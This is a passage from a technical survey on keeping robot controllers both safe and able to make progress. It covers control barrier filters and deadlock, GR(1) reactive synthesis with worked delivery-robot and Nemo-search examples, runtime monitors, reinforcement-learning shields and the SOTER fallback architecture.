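Another approach is to change the controller behind the filter. In an experiment in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026), some simulated robots at first got stuck at a circular obstacle. After training adjusted the controller together with the filter, every robot reached its goal. One saddle point seemed to remain, which is the best possible result for a linear controller. *Safe Stabilising Full-Order Affine Control Barrier Functions for Linear Systems (Extended)* (2026) derives a controller that keeps a linear system within the safety boundary by itself, so the filter never has to act and cannot cause a stall. However, the engineer must design this controller around the safety rule, whereas a filter can be added to an existing controller.

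Fixing deadlock in teams of robots requires some agreement about who gives way. *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution* (Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou, 2026) uses a matrix that sets how far each robot yields to each of the others. It proves that deadlock cannot occur if the matrix and the robots' controllers meet certain conditions. The filter may relax the barrier condition by a limited amount, so the robots have to keep a larger safety margin. Part of this relaxation is unavoidable because the robots' braking power is limited.

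In *FORMULA* (2026), four simulated robots stalled in front of an intersection they had to cross in formation. A detector then shifted their target positions, which got them moving again but temporarily took them out of the planned formation. Other new filters leave the problem open. *A Capability-Aware Backup-Recoverability Filter for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Navigation* (2026), which covers teams of robots with different abilities, states that its filter does not guarantee progress without deadlock.

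### Why a filter cannot replace a plan

If a controller's command is a continuous function of the robot's position alone, some stopping points are unavoidable. Robots that start well to one side of an obstacle pass it on that side. Between the starting points that lead left and those that lead right, there must be some that lead to neither, and robots that start there never reach the goal.

*Hybrid Feedback for Affine Nonlinear Systems with Application to Global Obstacle Avoidance* (2023) avoids this limit by letting the controller switch between modes. The current mode acts as a memory, which is already a very small plan. A robot that has started to go left around the disc can keep going left, even where going right looks equally good.

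To get around the wall, the robot has to move away from its goal before it can reach it. A planner with a map could give the robot two waypoints, (3, 6) and (0, 6), before the final goal. From (3, 0), the desired command would then point along the wall instead of into it, so the filter would leave it unchanged. From the second waypoint, the path to the goal at the origin is clear. The distance to the final goal rises for part of the trip, but the distance to the current waypoint keeps falling, and so does the number of waypoints left.

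The filter is still needed, because the map may be wrong or something may move into the robot's path. *Exact Signed-Distance Control Barrier Functions via Minkowski Operations for Safe Navigation* (2026) also recommends the filter as a complement to a global planner, and calls deadlocks inevitable when a robot relies on local barrier and Lyapunov conditions alone. If the robot meets a wall that is missing from the map, the filter prevents a crash but may leave the robot stuck there. Another component then has to detect the lack of progress and request a new route. On Alice, the check meant to do this was too slow.

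## Building a controller from safety and liveness requirements together

Reactive synthesis constructs a controller from its requirements, whereas in the earlier cases engineers built a controller first and then checked it or added a filter to it. The engineer writes down the safety rules, the goals and the assumptions about the environment. An algorithm then either constructs a controller that meets the rules and goals whenever the assumptions hold, or reports that no such controller exists.

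*Temporal-Logic-Based Reactive Mission and Motion Planning* (Kress-Gazit, Fainekos and Pappas, 2009) applies this method to mobile robots. In one mission, a robot moves through a workspace of 12 regions and looks for a character called Nemo in regions 1, 3, 5 and 8. If it finds him, it must stay where it is and turn on its camera. If he disappears, it must turn the camera off and resume the search. The algorithm produces an automaton that specifies the robot's next region and camera setting for each state and sensor reading. A lower-level controller then drives the robot from region to region.

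### A game between the robot and its environment

The robot does not control when Nemo appears, so a fixed route would not work for this mission. Synthesis therefore treats the mission as a game between the robot and its environment. In each round, the environment sets the sensor readings, and then the robot responds. A winning strategy works for every sequence of readings that the assumptions about the environment allow.

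A smaller game illustrates the computation. A store, a corridor, a lobby and a customer's room lie in a row. The robot must search the store for parcels and deliver them to the customer. In each round the environment opens or closes the door between the lobby and the customer's room, and then the robot stays put or moves to a neighbouring place. It can go through the door only when the door is open. With four places and two door positions, the game has eight states.

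Suppose the only requirement is a fire rule that forbids the robot from being in the corridor or the lobby while the door is closed. Six of the eight states satisfy it. The algorithm starts with these six and removes any state in which the environment has a move that the robot cannot answer without leaving the set. It repeats this until it finds no more states to remove. The remaining states form the winning region, from which the robot can obey the rule forever.

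The algorithm removes the state where the robot is in the lobby with the door open, because if the door closes, the robot cannot go forward and breaks the rule whether it stays or steps back into the corridor. The algorithm keeps the state where the robot is in the corridor with the door open, because the robot can retreat to the store from there. This leaves five states in the winning region. But the only way from the store to the customer is through the lobby, so a robot that stays in the winning region never delivers anything.

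### Adding goals

A specification that also contains goals is harder to solve. For temporal logic in general, synthesis time can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the specification. Kress-Gazit and colleagues use a restricted form called GR(1), short for "generalised reactivity of rank 1". A GR(1) specification requires that if the environment starts correctly, obeys its rules at every step and does certain things again and again, the robot does the same with its own rules and goals. The Nemo mission fits this form.

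| | Assumed of the environment | Required of the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Nemo is not in view | It is in region 1, 2 or 3 with the camera off |
| Every step | Nemo appears or disappears only while the robot is in region 1, 3, 5 or 8 | It moves only between adjacent regions. If it sees Nemo, it stays and films. Otherwise the camera is off |
| Again and again | Nothing | For each of the four search regions, the robot is there or Nemo is in view |

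The bottom row contains the liveness requirements. In general they have the form

(□◇p₁ ∧ … ∧ □◇pₘ) → (□◇q₁ ∧ … ∧ □◇qₙ),

where the p's are the things the environment does again and again and the q's are the robot's goals.

Nemo could remain in region 5 forever. The robot would then have to stay and film him, so it would never search region 1 again. Without the words "or Nemo is in view" in the goals, no controller could satisfy both the goals and the rule about staying.

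GR(1) cannot express some requirements, such as that a condition eventually becomes true and then stays true. Kress-Gazit and colleagues report that it could express most of the tasks they encountered, either directly or after some rewriting.

### Computing the controller

This version of the example drops the fire rule and assumes that the door opens again and again. The robot has two goals, to keep returning to the store and to keep returning to the customer's room. *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs* (Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues, 2011) describes an algorithm that solves such games with three nested loops.

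The middle loop works backwards from one goal, such as the customer's room. It starts with the set of states in which the robot is there and adds those from which the robot can guarantee entering the set in one step. On its own, this loop would stop immediately, because the environment can keep the robot in the lobby by leaving the door closed.

The inner loop uses the assumption about the door to find states with the door closed in which the robot can wait, and from which it can enter the set as soon as the door opens. If the door never opens, the assumption is false and the robot does not have to reach its goal. The lobby with the door closed is one such state. The corridor with the door closed does not qualify yet, because if the door opened, the robot would still be at least one step short of the customer's room. The next round adds it, once the whole lobby is in the set.

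| Round | States added |
|---|---|
| 1 | Customer's room (door open or closed), lobby with the door closed |
| 2 | Lobby with the door open, corridor with the door closed |
| 3 | Corridor with the door open, store with the door closed |
| 4 | Store with the door open |

These round numbers work like the countdown in a liveness proof. As the robot heads for the customer, its number never rises, and the number can stay the same forever only if the door stays closed.

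The outer loop runs the other two loops for each goal and deletes any goal state from which the robot cannot go on to its next goal. In this example it deletes nothing, because the computation for the way back to the store also ends with all eight states. The robot can therefore win from any state, and its controller has to remember only which goal the robot is pursuing.

Bloem and colleagues report that the algorithm takes O(nm|Σ|²) steps, where n is the number of goals, m the number of things the environment must do again and again, and |Σ| the number of states. Each step computes all the states from which one player can force the game into a given set of states. For the delivery robot, nm|Σ|² is 2 × 1 × 8² = 128. Kress-Gazit and colleagues cite a cubic bound from an earlier paper on the algorithm. Bloem and colleagues explain that the earlier analysis was inaccurate, and that restarting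 each loop from previous results, instead of from scratch, makes the number of steps quadratic.

### What "unrealizable" means

If the fire rule is restored, the specification is unrealizable, meaning that no controller can satisfy it. For the delivery goal, the first pass of the outer loop leaves only the customer's room. The robot cannot get back to the store from there without entering the lobby, so the next pass deletes the customer's room too, leaving nothing.

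The environment's winning strategy is to keep the door open except when the robot is in the lobby. If the robot enters the lobby, the door closes and the robot breaks the fire rule. If it never enters, the door stays open, as the assumption requires, but the robot makes no deliveries.

A failed attempt to prove one controller correct may only mean that the controller is badly designed. But an unrealizable verdict means that no controller can meet the requirements, so the designer has to relax at least one of them. For example, the fire officer could let the robot wait in the lobby, or the customer could collect the parcels from the store.

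The designer could also strengthen the assumption by fitting a sensor that holds the door open while the robot is in the corridor or lobby. A controller then exists, but the robot's safety and progress both depend on the sensor working. Holding the door open only while the robot is in the lobby would not be enough, because the door could still close each time the robot entered the corridor and force the robot back to the store.

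Kress-Gazit and colleagues encountered an unrealizable specification in a larger mission, in which a robot herds dogs, cats and mice to separate meeting places in a workspace of 35 regions. Three of the original rules were:

- The robot must not herd a dog and a cat at the same time.
- If it senses a dog, it must herd that dog, unless it is busy with a cat.
- It must start herding a cat unless it is already herding a mouse.

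If a dog and a cat appear together, the robot cannot obey all three rules, so the algorithm produced no controller. The researchers changed the third rule so that the robot may ignore a cat when it also senses a dog. With a handwritten program, they might not have noticed the conflict until both animals appeared.

Knowing that a specification is unrealizable does not identify which rules conflict. Bloem and colleagues found that mistakes in a specification quickly become apparent, because it is unrealizable or the resulting system behaves nonsensically, but that finding the cause is "not at all easy". They cite methods that extract a small conflicting core from an unrealizable specification, and others that look for the smallest assumption that could be added to make it realizable.

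### Winning by breaking the assumptions

A GR(1) specification is an if-then statement, so it is true whenever the "if" part is false. Kress-Gazit and colleagues point out that a robot can therefore satisfy the specification because the environment fails to reach its goals, even if the robot caused that failure.

The delivery robot can make an assumption false once the designer has fitted the door sensor. Suppose the specification also assumes that the door closes again and again. If the robot drives into the corridor and parks there, the sensor holds the door open forever. The assumption is then false, so the robot satisfies its specification without delivering a parcel.

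If a specification is a single if-then statement with the safety rules included in both parts, a controller can satisfy it while breaking its own safety rules. In an example from Bloem and colleagues, the environment controls a signal x and the system controls a signal y. The specification assumes that x is always on and that x and y are equal infinitely often. It requires the system to copy x to y at every step and to turn y off infinitely often, which is impossible while x stays on. A controller that always sets y to the opposite of x breaks the copying rule but still counts as correct, because x and y are never equal and so the assumption fails.

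Bloem and colleagues prefer a stricter reading, in which the system must obey its safety rules for as long as the environment obeys its own. This makes the example unrealizable. They relate the problem to a lack of machine closure. The stricter reading enforces safety but doesn't guarantee progress, since the robot parked in the corridor obeys every safety rule.

Synthesis tools do produce controllers that win in this way. Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, tested a robot that shares a maze with a moving obstacle. The maze has three columns and two rows, and walls separate the upper and lower cells in the left and right columns, so the robot and the obstacle can change rows only in the middle column. The robot must keep visiting the upper left and lower right corners. The specification assumes that the obstacle keeps visiting the other two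 corners, so it cannot block the middle forever.

The sensible strategy is for the robot to wait for the obstacle to pass and then cross. The controller generated by a synthesis tool called slugs instead waits until the obstacle has moved to the upper row, then drives the robot into the lower left corner and keeps it there forever. This violates the assumption that the obstacle keeps visiting that corner, so the robot no longer has to visit its own corners. If the obstacle does not move at the start, the robot parks in the middle.

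### Remedies

Majumdar and colleagues add a requirement called non-conflictingness: whatever has happened so far, the environment must still have some way to do everything it is assumed to do again and again. The robot may delay the obstacle but not shut it out permanently. If the obstacle then uses the opportunities it gets, the assumptions hold and the robot achieves its goals.

This requirement concerns what remains possible at each point in a run. GR(1) formulas describe single traces, so they cannot express it. Majumdar and colleagues handle it by adding a fourth loop to the algorithm. The theoretical time complexity stays quadratic in the number of states, but in their experiments the modified algorithm took longer and produced larger controllers.

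| Maze (columns × rows) | Usual algorithm: states in controller | Time | New algorithm: states in controller | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 2 | 10 | under 1 s | 46 | under 1 s |
| 3 × 10 | 34 | under 1 s | 1,401 | 8 s |
| 3 × 20 | 64 | 21 s | 5,799 | 201 s |
| 25 × 2 | 94 | under 1 s | 2,144 | 4 s |
| 63 × 2 | 397 | under 1 s | 14,259 | 32 s |

In all five mazes, the usual algorithm returned a controller that blocked the obstacle. These controllers were small largely because a controller needs few states to keep the robot parked. When the researchers let the obstacle jump over the robot, blocking no longer worked, so the usual algorithm's controllers also had to do the real task. The controller for the largest maze grew from 397 states to 4,938.

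That experiment suggests a simpler precaution: assume only what the robot cannot prevent. The Nemo mission meets this condition because it includes no assumption that Nemo does anything repeatedly. The delivery robot does need such an assumption, because it depends on the door opening.

Non-conflictingness also has a weakness because it requires the environment to be flexible enough to use whatever opportunities the robot leaves it. In the maze, the robot may leave the upper right corner free while blocking the way back to the lower left. If the obstacle has to recharge in the lower left before it can go to the upper right, it is stuck, and the robot may be too.

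Other methods ask for more cooperation or assume more about the environment. Majumdar and colleagues compare three of them:

- Cooperative reactive synthesis first looks for a controller that makes both the assumptions and the goals come true. If there is none, it settles for one that reaches its goals when the environment cooperates in the right way.
- Assume-admissible synthesis expects the environment to pursue its own goals sensibly, without playing strategies that are clearly worse than others. This is a stronger assumption than Majumdar and colleagues make.
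- In obliging games, the system must always leave the environment a way to reach its goals, but must reach its own goals even if the environment does not. Such games are harder to win.

None of these methods covers an environment that breaks the assumptions made about it on its own. If the robot senses Nemo in region 9, or someone moves the robot by hand, its automaton will probably have no next step and the program will halt. Halting may be harmless in the search for Nemo, but it was not harmless for Alice at the intersection. The circuits that Bloem and colleagues synthesise may behave arbitrarily after such a violation. *Synthesizing Robust Systems with RATSY* (Bloem, Gamauf and colleagues, 2012) extends a synthesis tool so that its controllers behave reasonably even when assumptions fail temporarily.

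### Too many states

The computation needed for GR(1) synthesis grows quadratically with the number of states, and each additional yes-or-no sensor or action can double that number. The herding mission has 35 regions, three sensors and three actions, which gives 35 × 2⁶ = 2,240 combinations before the rules exclude any. Ten more sensors would make it about 2.3 million. On an ordinary desktop computer in 2009, Kress-Gazit and colleagues could compute an automaton with a few hundred states in seconds, but one with 50,000 states took about an hour.

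Bloem and colleagues saw similar results for a circuit that decides which of several devices may use a shared data bus. Synthesis took a few seconds for two devices, about an hour and a half for ten, and 21 hours for twelve. The circuit for ten devices was about a hundred times larger than a handwritten one, whose size barely depended on the number of devices. Most of the time went into constructing the strategy. Checking whether a controller existed took only a small fraction of the time, so an engineer can find out whether the requirements are realizable much sooner than they can get the controller.

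*Receding Horizon Temporal Logic Planning* (Wongpiromsarn, Topcu and Murray, 2010) reduces the problem by solving a short stretch at a time. Its design has three layers. A goal generator breaks the task into a series of smaller problems, a trajectory planner solves them, and a continuous controller carries out the resulting plan.

For example, a road of 20 cells, any of which may be blocked, has 20 × 2²⁰ states, or about 21 million. A stretch of five cells has only 5 × 2⁵, or 160. The vehicle solves the game for the next five cells, drives on, and solves the next game from its new position.

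These short games lead to the final goal only if each one ends in a state from which the vehicle can win the next, and the short-term goals get steadily closer to the final one. The first condition is an invariant and the second is a countdown, as in the liveness proofs for Alice and the ground robot. Synthesis for the whole road would have found dead ends automatically, but with short games the engineer has to find an invariant that excludes those beyond the current stretch, such as a one-way street blocked at the far end.

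### Language models that write the specifications

A synthesised controller can behave wrongly if its specification is wrong. Kress-Gazit and colleagues noted that writing formulas in the required form takes experience and is not always intuitive, and they hoped for interfaces closer to ordinary language. Language models can now translate instructions into temporal logic. In the studies that *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reviews, more than 90% of the resulting formulas were grammatically valid. But for open-ended tasks, no study reported an error rate below 10% for the formulas' meaning.

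*LTLGuard* (2026) reports that small models translate requirements more accurately when software forces their output to follow the grammar and gives them relevant examples. Some errors come from badly written requirements. One sentence in the test set was so garbled that its meaning was unclear even with the reference formula.

*Natural Synthesis* (2026) evaluates the whole process from English description to finished controller, though for hardware circuits rather than robots. Gemini 3.1 Pro translated 57 descriptions into formal specifications, which the researchers compared with correct handwritten versions. The table gives the averages over three runs.

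| Result of the translation | Number out of 57 |
|---|---|
| Still had syntax errors after three attempts | 12.7 |
| Provably equivalent to the correct specification | 9.3 |
| Provably different | 8.7 |
| The comparison ran out of time | 26.3 |

Almost half of the translations differed from the correct specification, counting only those for which the comparison produced a result. Some that differed may still be reasonable readings of an ambiguous description.

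The model then designed a circuit from each translation. On average, a model checker confirmed that 33.7 circuits satisfied the model's own specification, but it could confirm that only 25.7 of these also satisfied the correct one. So for about a quarter of the circuits that passed the first check, the proof did not establish that the circuit matched the description.

Language models are better at synthesis itself. On 1,586 problems from an annual synthesis competition, GPT-5.5 solved 1,467 and the best dedicated tool solved 1,297. The language model proposes a circuit, a model checker searches for a run that violates the specification, and the language model uses any violation to repair the circuit. If the specification is unrealizable, the language model instead proposes a winning strategy for the environment. The model checker verifies every accepted answer, so nobody has to trust the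 language model's reasoning. No such check exists for the translation unless someone has already written a correct specification.

Synthesis exposes some translation errors, because no controller can satisfy contradictory rules like those about the dog and the cat. An assumption that is mistakenly too strong is harder to notice, because it makes the specification easier to realize. If a translator turns "the door opens again and again" into "the door is always open", the delivery robot's specification becomes realizable even with the fire rule. The algorithm then returns a controller that is correct until the door first closes.

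## Overriding an untrusted controller: shields and safe fallbacks

Many robots depend on controllers that nobody has proved safe, such as neural networks or autopilots from outside suppliers. These controllers often perform better than any that engineers could verify, and synthesising a replacement for the whole task may take too long. An engineer can keep the untrusted controller and add a component that overrides it when it is about to break a rule. A control barrier function does this by slightly adjusting a continuous command. Other components replace one action with another, or switch to a simpler controller until the danger has passed.

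### What a monitor can enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider studied monitors that watch a program step by step and stop it when its next step would break a policy. He proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties, because no finite part of a run can reveal a violation of liveness.

One of Schneider's examples is a seller who must serve every customer who pays. After a customer pays, a monitor can block every action except serving that customer. But it cannot make the seller serve anyone, and a seller who stops working breaks no rule that the monitor can enforce.

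Monitors cannot enforce every safety property. "No user waits more than 60 seconds for a resource" is a safety property, but time keeps passing after a monitor stops the program, so the monitor can detect a violation but not prevent it. If the limit is 60 program steps instead, the monitor can enforce it by stopping the program, though the user then never gets the resource. A robot's delivery deadline has the same problem as the 60-second limit. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, refines Schneider's result by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe.

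Schneider also points out that a monitor for a stricter policy enforces the looser one too, because ruling out more runs never breaks a safety property. In the extreme case, the monitor allows nothing. A proof that a monitor enforces its policy therefore does not show how much progress the monitor prevents.

*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) considers monitors that can also suppress a program's actions and insert actions of their own. Such a monitor can hold back each action while making it appear to the program that the action was carried out. Once the held actions form an acceptable sequence, the monitor releases them all, much as a database commits a transaction.

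This method can enforce some liveness properties. For example, a policy may require a program that does anything to eventually perform an audit. The monitor enforces this without causing an audit, by holding back every action until the program performs one. If the audit never comes, no action takes effect, and a run in which nothing happens satisfies the policy.

There are other liveness properties that the monitor cannot enforce. For example, a policy might require a program to eventually close every file it opens. The program could comply while always opening the next file before closing the previous one. At least one file would then always be open, so the monitor would never reach a point where it could release the actions it was holding. Ligatti and colleagues show that a monitor can enforce this kind of policy if there is only one resource to open and close.

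Holding actions back also requires that nothing outside the monitor has to respond to them. As Ligatti and colleagues explain, a program cannot receive a reply to an email that the monitor has not sent. Similarly, a robot cannot pretend to drive to cell 5 and do the driving later. A robot's monitor has to decide on each move immediately, so it needs a model of what could happen next.

### How to compute a shield

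In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. It may try dangerous actions during training and still choose some afterward. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues prevent this with a shield, a component that blocks unsafe actions during and after training.

The engineer supplies a safety specification and a coarse model of how the environment can behave. An algorithm combines them into a game between the agent and its environment and computes the winning region, as in reactive synthesis. The shield permits an action only if it leads to a state in this region, whatever the environment does next.

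One of their examples is a water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. Water flows out at up to 1 litre per second. When the inlet valve is open, water flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second. To limit wear, the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change. The shield therefore enforces two limits:

- The agent may not open the valve above 93 litres. In three seconds, up to 6 litres could flow in, which would take the tank from 94 litres to its capacity.
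- The agent may not close the valve below 4 litres. In three seconds, up to 3 litres could flow out, which would empty a tank that held 3.

Opening the valve at 95 litres would not immediately break a rule, but the agent might then be unable to prevent an overflow. The shield rules out such states in advance. In this example, the algorithm needed a game with 602 states to find them.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield always leaves the agent at least one permitted action, so it cannot cause deadlock. They also prove that it blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model, that action could lead to a violation that the agent could not rule out later. Both results depend on the model, so the guarantee no longer holds if the real tank fills at 3 litres per second.

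### Offering safe actions or correcting unsafe ones

Before each step, a preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions, and the agent picks one. Because the agent can never choose an unsafe action, learning algorithms that converge on the best policy in an ordinary environment still converge on it with the shield in place.

A post-posed shield checks each action the agent chooses and replaces any that are unsafe. The agent needs no information about the shield, so an engineer can add one to a controller that is already trained. The agent can also submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield takes the first safe one.

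When a post-posed shield replaces an action, the designer has to decide what the agent should learn about the action it originally chose. One option is to punish the agent for the unsafe choice, which discourages that choice but does not guarantee that the agent will never repeat it. The other is to credit the unsafe choice with the reward that the replacement earned, which gives the agent no reason to stop proposing unsafe actions. Either way, the shield has to stay in place after training.

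Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on five tasks.

| Task | Safety rules | Time to compute the shield | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot in a 9 × 9 grid visits regions in order | Don't hit walls or stay on a bomb for more than two steps in a row | 2 s | The shielded agent earned the maximum reward. An unshielded agent with large penalties for unsafe actions did not |
| Robot in a 15 × 9 grid with a moving opponent | Don't hit the walls or the opponent | 0.6 s | Only a shielded agent that ranked three actions and received no penalties found the best path |
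| Simulated car drives around a block | Don't hit the walls | 2 s | The shielded car never crashed and learned faster. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end |
| Submarine in the video game Seaquest | Surface before oxygen runs out, but not early without having picked up any divers | Not given | No violations, and about the same score as without a shield |
| Water tank, with as little energy as possible | The rules above | Under 1 s | Agents found the best policy with or without a shield, but much sooner with one |

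The shields usually helped the agents learn, partly because an agent that submits a ranked list of actions can learn about several of them in one step. But in the larger grid, shielded agents that submitted only one action, or were penalized for corrected actions, settled on a worse path. Every shielded agent was safe, but its performance depended on what it learned from the corrections.

### Why reaching the goal is left to the learner

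In all five tasks, the goal appears only in the reward. Alshiekh and colleagues designed shields for problems where the engineer can write down the safety rules but does not know in advance how to perform well. Shields work by blocking actions, and no single action violates a requirement such as "eventually visit the blue region".

An agent with a shield can therefore still get stuck. For example, a shield that enforced only "charge at least 1" would not stop the corridor robot from stranding itself in cell 3. The robot may learn from the low reward to avoid this in later runs, but someone first has to carry it back to the charger.

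Current tools still divide the work this way. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a test in which an agent crosses slippery ground beside lava. The agent receives 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for slipping into the lava. The shield calculates the risk of each action and, depending on the limit the engineer sets, keeps the agent a minimum distance from the lava. In another test, the shield keeps the agent away from an opponent. Because the agent does not have to learn how to escape, it quickly learns to reach the goal.

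Allowing a small risk makes it harder to design a shield that is both safe and permissive. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) examines this problem in Markov decision processes, models in which each action has some probability of leading to each possible next state. Classical shields guarantee that the agent never reaches a bad state and never interfere with an agent that is already safe. Some probabilistic versions of these shields provide only limited safety, while others are too restrictive.

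Shielding is even harder when the probabilities are uncertain. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes the worst probabilities consistent with the data collected so far. Under this assumption, its shield permits every safe policy and no unsafe ones. In experiments, the agents earned more reward as they collected more data, because the worst case the shield had to allow for became less severe.

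### SOTER: switching between two controllers

Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *SOTER*, present a programming framework for robots that contain untrusted software. It uses the Simplex pattern, which has three parts:

- The advanced controller is fast, but nobody has proved it safe.
- The safe controller is slower, but engineers have verified that it keeps the robot safe.
- The decision module checks the robot's state at regular intervals and puts one of the two controllers in charge.

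The main example is a drone that patrols a city. At high speed, its standard autopilot made it overshoot waypoints and hit obstacles. A machine-learned controller also strayed dangerously from its path in some runs. Both controllers worked well most of the time, so replacing them completely would have made the drone slower for little benefit.

The decision module uses two sets of states. The safe set contains the states that satisfy the safety rule, and the "safer" set is a smaller set inside it. The time between checks is Δ. At each check, the module applies two rules:

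1. If the advanced controller is in charge and any commands could take the drone out of the safe set within 2Δ, the module switches to the safe controller.
2. If the safe controller is in charge and the drone is in the safer set, the module switches back to the advanced controller.

In one of their code examples, Δ is 150 milliseconds, so the module looks 300 milliseconds ahead. A drone with a top speed of 5 metres per second could fly 1.5 metres in that time. If it could leave the safe set within that distance, the safe controller has to take over.

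Desai and colleagues call a module well-formed if it meets five conditions.

| Condition | What it requires | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| P1a | The decision module runs every Δ, and both controllers run at least as often | Safety, because it is a deadline |
| P1b | Both controllers send their commands to the same outputs | Neither, because it concerns the program's structure |
| P2a | From any safe state, the safe controller keeps the drone in the safe set forever | Safety |
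| P2b | From any safe state, the safe controller eventually brings the drone into the safer set and keeps it there for at least Δ | Liveness |
| P3 | From the safer set, no commands can take the drone out of the safe set within 2Δ | Safety |

The safety proof uses the invariant that the drone is in the safe set while the safe controller is in charge, and that no commands can take it out of the safe set within Δ while the advanced controller is in charge. If a check finds that the second condition might fail before the next check, the safe controller takes over. It still has time to run at least once before the drone can leave the safe set, and by P2a it then keeps the drone safe. The proof depends on which commands the advanced controller can send, but not on how it chooses them.

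This proof does not use P2b. Without P2b, a safe controller could make the drone hover beside an obstacle forever and still meet all the safety conditions, but the advanced controller would never regain control. According to Desai and colleagues, most earlier systems of this kind had a rule for switching from the advanced controller to the safe one, but none for switching back.

### What the fallback cost

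Desai and colleagues timed the drone as it flew between four waypoints.

| Controller | Average time |
|---|---|
| Advanced controller only, which can cause collisions | 10 s |
| SOTER, which switches between the two | 14 s |
| Safe controller only | 24 s |

Flying with the safe controller alone adds 14 seconds to the trip, while switching adds 4. Part of this delay depends on the interval Δ. With a longer interval, the decision module must check further ahead, so the safe controller takes over further from the obstacles and stays in control for longer. A shorter interval gives the advanced controller more time in control but may lead to more frequent switching. In SOTER, the programmer chooses Δ.

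The team also ran 104 hours of simulation, in which the drone flew about 1,500 kilometres between random points. The safe controllers prevented a potential failure 109 times, or about once an hour. The advanced controllers controlled the drone more than 96% of the time.

There were also 34 crashes, about one every three hours. In every case, the decision module had ordered the switch, but the computer did not run the safe controller in time. This violated condition P1a, so the proof did not cover these flights. Desai and colleagues believe that an operating system with guaranteed timing would prevent such crashes. As with the Remote Agent, the problem was the order in which a computer ran its tasks, which the plan and the safety rule left out.

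### The battery and the planner

The drone's software contains three SOTER modules, one each for flight control, the battery and the planner. Desai and colleagues prove that if every module is well-formed and no two modules control the same outputs, all their safety invariants hold at the same time. In *SOTER on ROS*, Shivakumar, Torfah and colleagues (2020) later used several modules in a simulated multi-robot surveillance task and reported that the system remained safe despite its untrusted components.

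The planner module protects only part of plan correctness, because it requires a route to be free of obstacles but not to lead to the goal. When the team added bugs to a standard planning program so that some of its routes passed through obstacles, the module kept those routes from reaching the drone. The patrol is also meant to keep visiting every surveillance point, which is a liveness property that none of the three modules enforces.

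In the battery module, the safe controller lands the drone from its current position when the charge is below a threshold. This threshold is the charge needed to land from the drone's maximum height plus the most charge the drone could use within 2Δ. The advanced controller regains control only when the charge is above 85%.

Landing does not recharge the battery, so P2b holds only if someone or something recharges the drone on the ground. The module reserves enough charge to land but not to fly home, so the drone may land far from its charger, much like the corridor robot that stopped in cell 3.

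### Dead ends

A shield finds dangerous states in advance by solving a game that covers the agent's whole future. SOTER's decision module looks only 2Δ ahead and relies on the safe controller to recover from any safe state, so the engineer must exclude from the safe set any state from which recovery is impossible.

The battery module defines a safe state as one with a charge above zero. By this definition, a drone high in the air with 1% charge is safe, although it may be unable to land before the battery runs out. Strictly speaking, the safe controller then fails P2a. In practice, the drone does not reach this state, because the switching rule reserves enough charge to land.

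Both methods keep the agent out of states in which it can no longer stay safe, but not out of states in which it can no longer reach its goal. P2b also guarantees that the advanced controller regains control, but that controller may then steer the drone towards the same obstacle again. P3 leaves it in control for at least Δ each time, which prevents very rapid switching. The drone could still alternate between the two controllers forever, much as Alice alternated between braking and replanning.

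### Shields that keep the goal reachable

In *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025) compute the winning region from a specification that includes goals as well as safety rules. The shield blocks any action after which the agent could no longer guarantee both. For the corridor robot, the shield would enforce the strict rule that the charge must exceed the distance to the charger, without anyone having to work that rule out.

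The agent can then always reach its goals, but the shield does not force it to, and only the reward gives it a reason to try.

Georgescu and colleagues also deal with environments that break the designer's assumptions. In their example, a mine pump must run after the water rises too high, but must stay off after methane appears, because of the risk of explosion. The original specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together, and the two rules conflict if they do.

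When the system detects such a violation, it weakens the assumption to match what happened. If no controller can satisfy the new specification, it weakens the requirements too, then computes a new shield. In the mine, the new rule requires pumping only when there is no methane. The researchers trained agents while the original assumption held, then tested them in an environment that violated it.

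| Controller | Tests in which it met the repaired rules | Average reward (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed controller for the original rules | 0% | −821 |
| Fixed controller for the repaired rules | 100% | −1,018 |
| Learning agent without a shield | 0% | −672 |
| Learning agent with a fixed shield for both original rules | 0% | −747 |
| Learning agent with an adaptive shield | 100% | −765 |

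With the adaptive shield, the agent lost some reward compared with having no shield, but much less than with the fixed controller that also met the rules. However, the perfect score only measures success against the repaired rules, which are weaker than the original ones. The original pumping rule is also a safety property, so the system gave up part of one safety rule to keep another.

In Seaquest, the system gave up goals instead. The submarine had to reach any depth where a diver appeared, without running out of oxygen. When the oxygen began to run out twice as fast as the specification assumed, the system dropped only the depths that the submarine could no longer reach safely. The agent never ran out of oxygen and scored 59 on average. Two other safe learning methods also kept the submarine safe, but scored only 20 and 22 because they were too cautious.

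Adding a goal can also reveal a missing assumption. The researchers added the requirement that high water must always eventually be cleared. No controller could guarantee this, because methane might remain in the mine forever, so they had to assume that two consecutive steps without methane would keep recurring. A shield that covers only safety does not need this assumption, so its designers may never notice that progress depends on it.

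### Shields that push the agent towards its goal

Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the STARs*, present a shield that enforces goals as well as keeping them reachable. It works with agents that choose actions at random according to learned probabilities. The shield sets the probability of every unsafe action to zero. It also identifies the actions that lead towards the goal and counts how often the agent could have taken one but did something else. Each time, it raises the probability of those actions by γ, then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. The count returns to zero once the agent takes one of those actions.

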